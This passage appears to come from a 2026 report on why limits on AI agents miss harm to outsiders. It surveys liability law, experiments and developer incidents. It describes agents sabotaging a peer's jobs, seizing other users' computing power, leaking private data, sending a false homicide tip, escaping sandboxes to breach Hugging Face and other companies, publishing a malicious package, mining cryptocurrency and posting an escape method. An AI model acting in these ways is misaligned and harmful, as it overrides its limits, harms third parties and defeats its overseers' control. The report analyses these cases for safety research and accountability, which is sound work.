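Neither measure works well for the manufacturer's agent. Sending the price list hardly changes what the agent itself can do next, so attainable utility preservation would barely register the supplier's loss. Relative reachability would register it in principle, because the agent can't return to a world in which the rival has never seen the prices, but this would require a model of all the states a market can be in. The best-known results for both methods come from small grid worlds and games. The 2026 payment schemes went back to lists of harms, with prices set by hand where they were needed.

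### Outsiders who signed nothing

The supplier and the firm accused of selling counterfeits have no claim on any underwriter, deposit or reserve, so they have to sue, and the manufacturer is the obvious defendant. If he can't pay, they might turn to the company that built the model. Cheng Hua and colleagues point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability to customers at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. The supplier never accepted those terms, so the cap should not bind it, but it still needs a legal basis for its claim.

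The law on liability for AI agents is unsettled. In August, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported that nobody was quite sure who is liable when an agent breaks into an outside company without any human telling it to. The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with agents.

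Several American proposals would help outsiders more directly. Under the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has proposed, outsiders could sue an AI developer more easily, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, covers AI systems as products. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a claimant as any person who brings a liability action, so the definition does not require a purchase.

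The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model state law that would make developers of the most advanced AI models pay for catastrophic harm even if the victim could not prove negligence or a defect. According to the group's summary, the law would also void contracts that make others cover the developer's costs, and would leave existing negligence law in place. The supplier would have to rely on negligence law, because $20,000 of lost business is not a catastrophe.

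A court judgment is worth little if the defendant has no money, so victims depend on liability insurance almost as much as policyholders do. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer can use them to stop a business's general liability policy from covering injury, property damage or libel that arises from generative AI. With such an exclusion, the manufacturer's policy may cover a libel by his sales staff but not the same words from his AI agent.

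The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If it became law, the supplier could sue the developer, a much richer company than a small manufacturer. But the supplier would still have to find out that an agent had sent its price list to a rival, when all it can see is that the rival has started to quote slightly lower prices.

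## Experiments and audits

The supplier can't see who leaked its prices, but a researcher who builds a simulated workplace can log every action in it and check who lost what. Several groups did this in 2026, and others audited products already on sale or tested persuasion on real people. Most of these studies count what agents did, whereas the proofs earlier in the report give the most an agent could do within some limit.

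### Two agents and one queue

Companies usually give software permissions by role, and roles are broad. An agent on a security team may be able to change every incident in the queue, although its job is to resolve only one. To study what agents do with the extra access, Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, ran two copies of the same model side by side, gave each a written list of its responsibilities, and let both change everything.

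In her main experiment, each agent had to get its own software release through a shared pool of test machines before a deadline. It could also cancel the other agent's jobs, which took that agent's score from 100 to 0. In the competitive version, agent i's reward was

$$R_i = 50 + \frac{S_i - S_j}{2}$$

where S_i is its own score and S_j is the other agent's. An agent that fails while its peer succeeds gets 50 − 50 = 0. If it wrecks the peer's release, both score 0 and it gets 50. Nothing in its instructions told it to interfere.

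Kanchi varied whether the rewards were competitive, whether the agent's menu of possible actions listed the ones against its peer, and whether the menu stated what those actions would achieve. The tool for cancelling the peer's jobs was available throughout. With competitive rewards, the agents interfered in this many of 52 runs:

| Menu | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
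| Action against the peer not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, with its effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Permissions were the same in all three setups, so under a limit based on permissions they would count as equally dangerous. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs across this setting and a second one, but each group had only 10 to 20 runs, and Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test. The reason both models usually gave for refusing was the harm to the other agent. They said much less often that the work wasn't theirs.

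Kanchi then tested whether enforcing the boundary protects the peer. Each agent now had one security incident to resolve before a deadline and needed a turn in a single shared slot, which went to the more severe incident. If neither cheated, both finished with two rounds to spare, so any missed deadline was avoidable. The two defences were a program that refused every action on an incident assigned to someone else and a smaller model that judged each action before it ran.

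Without a defence, the peer missed its deadline in 15 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14 of 40 with DeepSeek, and none with GLM-5. With the program as the defence, it missed none, and with the judge, it missed one, in a run with Sonnet. This is good evidence for containment, because blocking the forbidden actions removed almost all the harm instead of moving it elsewhere.

The remaining harm came from an action the agent was allowed to take. An agent may set the severity of its own incident, and if it exaggerates, it pushes its peer out of the slot. Both defences allowed this because the incident was the agent's own. It happened five times in the 240 defended runs, and once it made the peer miss its deadline. The first section calls this a wrong unit. The action went through the checkpoint, but the checkpoint recorded whose incident it was, while the harm depended on whether the severity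 was true. To catch the lie, a checker would need to get the true severity from someone other than the agent.

There was only one missed deadline in 240 runs, but the two spare rounds meant that a peer who lost the slot could usually still finish. The same lie would probably do more harm in a tighter queue. Kanchi tested only two agents at a time, and it was always clear who owned what. Her experiment shows that this kind of harm can occur even when the boundary works, but not how often an owner should expect it.

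### Orders that can lose more than the account holds

Limits on order size have a similar gap, and people already rely on them with real money. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) audited AI agents that trade options. They screened 765 projects on GitHub and scored 26 systems in detail: all eight broker interfaces for agents that they found, two academic systems, the seven most popular open-source projects, and nine less popular ones chosen to cover different designs. Of the 26, 17 can trade with no mandatory human step, and 13, including six of the eight broker interfaces, can reach an unlimited loss.

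A *call option* gives its buyer the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until a certain date. The seller collects a fee, the *premium*, and must hand over the shares if the buyer wants them. A seller who already owns the shares is covered. An uncovered seller has to buy them at whatever they cost by then. If the share price S ends above the strike K, and the premium was c per share, the uncovered seller loses

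$$100 \times (S - K - c)$$

Suppose an agent has $5,000 in its account and sells one uncovered call on 100 shares, with a strike price of $100, for $1 a share. If the shares rise to $120, it loses $19 a share, or $1,900. If they jump to $180 overnight on news of a takeover, it loses $7,900, which empties the account and leaves the owner owing $2,900. The possible loss is unlimited because a share price has no ceiling. Brokers demand a deposit against such positions and can close them early, but they can't act in time if the price jumps while the market is shut.

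Wang and Saxena cite a fund run by people that had sold uncovered natural-gas options in 2018. After the price jumped 18 percent, the fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe the broker more.

Traders normally limit the risk of selling an option by buying a second one. In the paper's example, a trader sells a *put*, which obliges him to buy 100 shares at $100 each if its holder wants to sell, and buys another put with a strike of $95. He collects a net $1 a share and can lose at most $400. Without the second put, he can lose $9,900. A limit of one contract on the put he sells allows the trade with or without the second put. A spending cap works even worse, because both versions bring in money, and the riskier one brings in more because he doesn't pay for the second put.

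Ten of the 22 systems that can place orders enforce some limit outside the model before a trade goes through, but only four of the 22 calculate the maximum loss and limit it. Of the 13 systems where losses can be unlimited, four cap the size of an order, which does not limit the loss. Human approval may not help much either. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation make the customer approve every order, but a spread that has lost its protective half looks like a routine order that earns a premium.

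This problem is much easier to fix than a false review, because anyone who has the complete order can calculate its exact worst loss at expiry. The broker Alpaca refuses uncovered options. Whether the same agent software's losses are limited can therefore depend on the broker.

Wang and Saxena scored public code and documentation without running the agents. They used one human coder, helped by a language model, and did not measure whether a second coder would agree. They found no public report of an options agent losing money this way. Hand-picking nine of the systems does not explain the result, since 11 of the other 17 can also reach an unlimited loss. The audit is strong evidence that common limits miss the largest losses, but it does not show how often those losses occur.

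### One agent each, or one for everybody

An options loss falls first on the agent's owner, but when several people's agents share something, such as a budget or a calendar, the harm can fall first on the other users. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared groups in which each user had an agent with groups in which one agent served everybody. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings, tested up to five models, and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

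In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of *tokens*, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for when people use their models. In the second, programmers queue to merge their code before a deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic has to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displace. The table shows the share of the best possible result that groups of separate Claude agents achieved when they could message one another.

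| Setting | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arrange group meals and trips, and one user has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

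The token budget capped how many tokens the researchers could lose, but it did not make the agents finish the important jobs first. In larger teams, many agents never acted. For Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 percent to 10 percent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

Some agents took computing power from other users by stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 agents about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never. Runs with these takeovers usually had higher group scores than runs without them, so a manager who watched only the group's total would have counted the takeovers as an improvement despite the harm to other users.

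Better procedures prevented many of the failures. In the meal and trip tasks, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when the cases were rerun without the rule. In the clinic task, stricter booking instructions raised the rate for Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent, well above the rate for the single agent without those instructions.

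The researchers designed the scenarios to make users' requests conflict, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary offices. They also used Claude models to judge whether an agent had consent, and didn't check those judgements against human ones. A single agent serving all users also has to read all their requests, which a supplier and its rival are unlikely to accept.

### Leaks in jobs done well

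An agent can finish its task and still give away information the task didn't require. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AgentCIScope* using *contextual integrity*, the idea that whether information may pass from one person to another depends on the setting. For example, a doctor may receive a patient's diagnosis but may not pass it on to the patient's employer. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate. The agent finds the candidate's background check among the files and includes it in the update.

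Guo and colleagues built 936 such office tasks from invented data, spread over 11 applications such as email, calendars and chat. They gave the tasks to 12 agents, each a language model paired with the software that runs it, and repeated every task five times. Every agent completed at least 93 percent of the tasks on the first run. The share of tasks in which the agents also leaked something ranged from 32.5 percent, for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, to 94.4 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. The Gemini agent completed 99 percent of its tasks, so an owner who checked only whether the work was done would have been satisfied with it.

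The software around the model also affected how often it leaked information. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 percent of tasks when it ran in another program, OpenClaw. Agents were better at protecting obviously secret information. On average, they leaked credit-card details 17 percent of the time and personal preferences 85 percent.

The leaks in the repeated runs cluster in particular tasks, a pattern that Guo and colleagues do not dwell on. If each run of a task had an independent 32.5 percent chance of a leak, about 86 percent of tasks (1 − 0.675⁵) would leak at least once in five runs. The actual figure for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code was 46 percent. An owner who tests his agent's regular jobs a few times therefore has a fair chance of finding the ones prone to leaks.

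These leakage rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers first tried each task on another agent and kept only those that made it leak. They also worded the instructions to lead agents to say too much, for instance by asking for a briefing that readers could understand on its own. The comparison between agents is therefore more informative than the percentages. A second set of tests, *CI-Work* (2026), found a trade-off that makes the problem harder to fix. When GPT-5 had longer, more detailed documents to work from, it passed on more of what the recipient needed but also leaked more information the recipient shouldn't see.

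### Fourteen minutes of argument, or eight weeks

Tests with simulated colleagues can't show whether an agent could talk a real clerk into a payment, but large experiments have studied AI persuasion on people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

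The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved their listeners by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved theirs by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm trailed the AI systems by 5.9 points, and no human persuader reliably beat the AI systems.

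The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters whom they had coached in the meantime. Inaccurate claims were associated with changes of mind about as strongly as accurate ones were. Limiting the length and speed of messages would make an agent less persuasive, so this is a rare case where a simple count might track the harm, but the agent would still be as persuasive as a very good debater.

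In the fourth experiment, listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI by 21.3 pence. The donations came out of the listeners' money, so a meter on the AI's own account would have recorded none of them.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months its effect on a new donation was too small to detect. This fading is less reassuring for payments than for opinions, because it does not return the money already donated.

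Hackenburg and colleagues studied paid volunteers who had signed up to chat with a stranger, whom people in ordinary life can ignore, and the largest possible donation was £1. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life. They built their own AI assistant, recruited American voters, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups had a normal assistant, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

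Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was about 1 percentage point for the covert argument, which is within the margin of error (−1.6 to 3.7), and about 21 points for the open conversation.

The covert assistant rarely got a chance to argue. It brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When the subject did come up, the assistant typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Its users still rated it as slightly more biased than the normal assistant and were less willing to keep using it.

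The comparison is slightly biased against covert persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while much of the covert effect had time to fade. Among people whose last opening to raise the topic came within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about 0.10. That is still less than a third of the open conversation's 0.36, although this smaller comparison is not randomised.

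The donation experiment and the open conversation support the worry about influence that loss limits don't count. A few minutes of text can change what people think and what they pay for, at almost no cost to the persuader. The covert result weakens a different worry, that an assistant could gradually shift its users' opinions without their noticing. It doesn't show how fast people come to rely on an assistant's advice, the quantity in Oberman's model, because Velez and colleagues measured opinions about one policy.

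An agent that emails a clerk is in between, because it doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up, but the clerk can delete the message. Neither experiment measured how often people answer such messages, and the expected harm depends on that rate as much as on the agent's skill.

### Getting accounts and computing power

The evidence on whether agents can build up their own resources is more limited and older. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without help. These skills include obtaining computing power, passing the kind of identity check banks use, and setting up working copies on other machines. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with results from the third quarter of 2025, found that several of these skills were improving, but only in simplified and controlled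 settings.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and cryptocurrency, describes models that could rent cloud servers but could not complete the whole chain of steps. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. Researchers disagree about how close models are to replicating on their own. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies from 2025, one of which found that models were nearing this ability and the other that they fell short. According to the review, neither study had a model keep itself running through a realistic series of challenges, such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection.

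The 2025 results probably understate what agents can do now. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models can copy themselves onto other machines in tests, and cites an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that rate held, task length would have grown about thirteenfold in the fifteen months since the AISI results. Being able to complete longer tasks doesn't directly give an agent money or servers, but several of the missing steps required persistence.

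The identity check also matters less for an agent with an owner. A rogue model has to pretend to be somebody, whereas the manufacturer's agent works for a real customer with a payment card. The sign-up system that Cloudflare and Stripe built lets such an agent open an account with its owner's agreement. Tests of a model acting alone may therefore overestimate how hard it is for an ordinary business agent to end up with more than its owner intended.

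A model that can obtain resources when a tester asks it to may never do so unasked. The takeovers in *Worse Together* are more direct evidence on this point, because GPT and Qwen agents seized computing power during an ordinary job that did not require it. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. None of these studies measures how quickly a working agent's money or accounts grow.

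### What the laboratory leaves out

Outside the persuasion experiments, no real person could be hurt in these studies. The agent that missed its deadline in Kanchi's queue had no customers, and the candidate whose background check leaked did not exist. Researchers can't leak real people's records to see what happens, so they can record that a leak occurred but not whether it led to a lost customer or a lawsuit. In the notation of the first section, they count events that belong in U without measuring U. None of them gave an agent a dollar limit and then added up what everybody else lost, which is the comparison the manufacturer needs.

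Researchers can get almost any rate of harm by their choice of scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with its peer in none of 52 runs or in all of them, depending on what its menu displayed. Guo and colleagues discarded the tasks in which their trial agent behaved well. Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which people should be easy to persuade and still found a small effect, which makes their result more convincing. Researchers also can't test for a harm they haven't thought of. *AgentCIScope* checks for 39 kinds of personal information, so an agent that sent a supplier's price list to a rival could get a perfect score.

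Most of the tests are also short. Kanchi's release deadline came in the twelfth round, and the token budget covered a single night. Even the eight weeks in the persuasion study may be too few for someone to stop checking an assistant's work, or for an agent to reinvest what it earns. Longer studies can become outdated because models change so quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues began collecting data in October 2025, and by the time they contacted their listeners again in September 2026, OpenAI had released a newer generation of models than any they had tested.

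## Incidents during developers' own tests and training

AI companies run far more tests on agents than academic researchers do. Most of these tests are meant to prevent harm by isolating the agent, not to measure the harm it does. The agent works in a sandbox full of invented companies, where its actions should not harm anyone, so the developer records little beyond whether it finished the task. In 2026 the isolation failed in several tests, and some tests were never isolated at all. Agents reached a police department, private companies and government websites, and nobody was measuring the effects on those organizations.

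### An invented tip about a homicide

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its developer, Anthropic, had set it to invent and carry out small tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about the homicide and had a form for submitting tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report at length.

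Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the false homicide tip as a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted, and does not say the model broke an explicit rule. Such a tip is arguably destructive, since it can waste detectives' time or bring suspicion on an innocent person, but a model that checks only whether an action deletes or breaks something would allow it.

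The limit did not count the harm because its list sorted actions by kind, and the harm depended on whether the words in the form were true.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that, according to police, the tip was flagged as spam and never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why it was flagged. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says instead that the tip entered police records and only the email announcing it went to spam. The police are better placed to know what their investigators received, but if the tip is in the records, it could mislead anyone who opens the file later. In both versions, a spam filter, rather than any of Anthropic's precautions, kept detectives from acting on the tip.

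Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reported that the company was then preparing to publish its findings. The police called the delay unacceptable and asked for safeguards against tests that affect city systems without the city's knowledge. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

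The same Anthropic report describes three other kinds of unintended action. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, used outside web services to get around limits in their page-fetching tool, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee.

The unpaid fee is an example of a misleading meter reading. If an agent took a hypothetical $30 worth of data without paying, the seller would lose $30 of revenue but the agent's spending would stay at zero, so the owner would see a cheaper run than if the agent had paid. The limits in the fetching tool failed for a different reason, which is that the agent found a route they did not cover.

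Anthropic describes the real-world effect of all these cases as minimal. It withholds the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The organisations include US federal, state and local agencies, all of which Anthropic has notified. Withholding the names is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the effects were minimal. The Philadelphia case is the only one in the report in which a victim has publicly given its own account.

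### The search for test answers at Hugging Face

OpenAI's most serious case began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In July, OpenAI was running the test on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. It had reduced the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers, to find out the most they could do. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they broke out of the test environment and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other people.

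Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts. In its first disclosure and later updates, OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts on four other services. Agents relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two.

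Isolation was the limit here, and when it failed, nothing else recorded what the agents did to others. The damage therefore came by an uncovered route. The quantity also changed, because the agents gained more access as they worked. They started with the tools OpenAI had given them and ended with other people's login details and administrator powers over part of Hugging Face's systems. A limit calculated from their starting permissions would have been out of date within days.

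OpenAI had several chances to notice before Hugging Face suffered any damage. Its report gives this sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The next day, staff found that agents had taken it over, and shut it down.
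- On 7 July, the security tests resumed. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion.
- On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. The alert of 27 June is the most instructive because staff looked into it. They saw unusual activity inside the company's network and judged it by what it was doing there, where it had so far done little harm.

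OpenAI's first statement credited its own security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true of OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its side. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model was behind it. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, and it could not use commercial models from OpenAI or Anthropic for the analysis because their safety restrictions got in the way, according to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. OpenAI had relaxed safeguards for its own agents, but they still applied to Hugging Face. Hugging Face used open-source models instead, and OpenAI later gave it special access.

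The two companies' early accounts of how the agents got in also differed, materially so according to The Record, and OpenAI's August report contains elements of both. OpenAI's running page on the affair, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, explains that the company first treated the intrusion as a security problem and later came to see it as *misalignment*, meaning that its models had pursued hard tasks by means it did not intend. This change meant that OpenAI had to review everything its models had done, rather than just look for more security holes.

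### User images and "agent spam"

The wider search also found harm that no security alarm would detect. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that agents in its research environment had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, so a stranger would have needed the address to find an image. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, but that is not the same as agreeing to publication.

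OpenAI removes account details from user data before training on it, and a filter then removes names, contact details and account numbers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that the company says it cannot link the images to anybody's account. Like a count of bits, the filter can miss sensitive information, because a photograph of a face, a passport or a child's bedroom may contain none of the items on its list. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the anonymised data could still carry personal details, and the company would not say whether the images showed real people.

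The images are not linked to accounts, which protects the users but leaves OpenAI with no obvious way to notify them. OpenAI has asked the hosting sites to take the images down. When Mills (2026) described the case in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, most were gone but some were still public. OpenAI had stated in its August report that the Hugging Face activity did not affect customer data. That statement covers different runs, so the two disclosures are compatible, but a reader in August could easily have found it more reassuring than was warranted.

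OpenAI also named a milder problem, "agent spam", in which its agents posted material on other people's websites. The posts could alter the information on a site, and somebody had to clean them up. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists this alongside the bypassing of access controls and the use of exposed credentials. A permissions check would probably pass most of this material, because many sites let anyone post. The harm is the time someone spends removing the posts, or the mistake of a reader who believes them.

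Government websites were among those affected. OpenAI's models read US Census Bureau data with developer keys that were already public, and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. OpenAI found no evidence that its agents had compromised the SEC or gained improper access to Census accounts. If that is right, the two agencies suffered little beyond the trouble of checking. An Australian case sounds worse, because Mills reports that Transluce, an AI research organisation, had uncovered details about OpenAI agents that breached a government website there.

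A person briefed on OpenAI's review told Reuters that the company had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. OpenAI itself spoke of notifying dozens of outside parties, but a single incident can affect several parties, and OpenAI says a notification does not always mean a serious breach. The company was still reviewing old activity and expected this to take months.

### Four break-ins that began with a wrong setting

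After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests, the test environment had never been cut off from the internet, and nobody had checked whether it was.

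In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the imaginary one in four separate runs. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. Anthropic's July report mentions that the model extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's second report, published on 9 September, adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The deletions are a different kind of loss for the company and its customers, because resetting passwords does not restore deleted records.

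Claude Mythos 5 harmed a company it had not been looking for. It published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

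The agent needed an email address to publish the package, and it concluded that it needed a phone number to get one. It tried to raise money for the number, including by using credentials for online payment services and looking for cryptocurrency, but every attempt failed. It then found a free email provider that did not ask for a phone number. As with the manufacturer's $0 cap, lack of money blocked one route to the harm but left a free one open.

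An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application before it concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found no way to do so.

Anthropic's two reports give different causes for the incidents. In July the company thought they were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the break-ins partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets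 the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. It also gives the research model less credit for deciding to stop, which may have been luck, because that model kept attacking in most reruns.

The later account rests on more work and is less flattering to the company, both of which are reasons to prefer it. But the original explanation still matters for counting harm, because the people running the tests believed every target was imaginary, whether or not the models did, and so had no reason to measure damage to any of them.

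### A test with the internet switched on

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a case in which it gave Claude Mythos 5 a similar task on a simulated network and deliberately enabled internet access, as it normally did in such tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21 percent), in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

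The limit on the agent was the scope of the exercise, and that limit failed. Permission to use the internet does not measure harm, because it covers both reading a manual and breaking into somebody's account. Complete mediation, meaning a check on every action, would not have helped without a rule about which strangers the agent could affect and how.

Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. The institute's rate was about one in five. These figures don't give a single rate for how often tests harm outsiders, because Anthropic counted unauthorised access to outside systems, while the institute counted any unsanctioned action that affected somebody. Many of Anthropic's runs may also never have used the internet.

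Two further cases had less clear victims. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME used the team's computers to mine cryptocurrency during training, although no task required it. A firewall at Alibaba's cloud service alerted the team, which at first took the activity for an ordinary security problem. The mining used the team's own computing budget, so the loss was the owner's. A meter that counted hours of computing would have recorded the mining as training. The agent had also started to turn its computing allowance into money, on which there may have been no limit.

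In the other case, testers told Claude Mythos Preview to break out of a sandbox and send an email. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, lists the posts as an incident in themselves. The entry leaves out any later misuse of the details, for which the database has no evidence.

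### The cases compared

| Case | Limit in place | Did it hold? | Outsiders affected | Detection | Why the harm went uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, police tip | List of forbidden actions | Yes, if a false tip is not "destructive" | Philadelphia police | After 72 days | Wrong unit |
| Claude models, data behind a fee or token | The data owners' restrictions | No | Unnamed organisations | Anthropic reported it on 9 October | Wrong unit |
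| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | No internet access | No | Hugging Face; holders of accounts on four other services | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19 July | Uncovered route; changed quantity |
| OpenAI models, 53 images | Filter for names and other identifiers | Unclear | ChatGPT users | OpenAI reported it on 25 September and would not date the posts | Wrong unit; uncovered route |
| OpenAI models, agent spam | The websites' own access rules | Often, probably | Website operators and readers | During the review that began in July | Wrong unit |
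| Claude models, four break-ins | No internet access, or so the testers thought | It was never in force | Several companies; 15 systems that ran the package | Up to about seven months | Uncovered route |
| Claude Mythos 5, UK institute's test | Scope of the exercise | No, in 9 of 43 runs | Real people and organisations | The institute reported it on 4 August | Wrong unit |
| ROME, cryptocurrency mining | The tasks set in training | No | None reported; the team bore the cost | Firewall alarms during training | Wrong unit; changed quantity |
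| Claude Mythos Preview, public posts | The testers' instructions | No | None confirmed | Anthropic reported it with the model's test results | Uncovered route |

Some entries in the last column are debatable. For example, the images got out through a route that OpenAI did not control well enough, but a better filter might have made that harmless. None of the limits in the table was a spending cap, so the cases do not test one directly. They do show that limits on access and on kinds of action can also miss harm, even though these are more closely tied to harm than spending is.

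### Old logs and late notices

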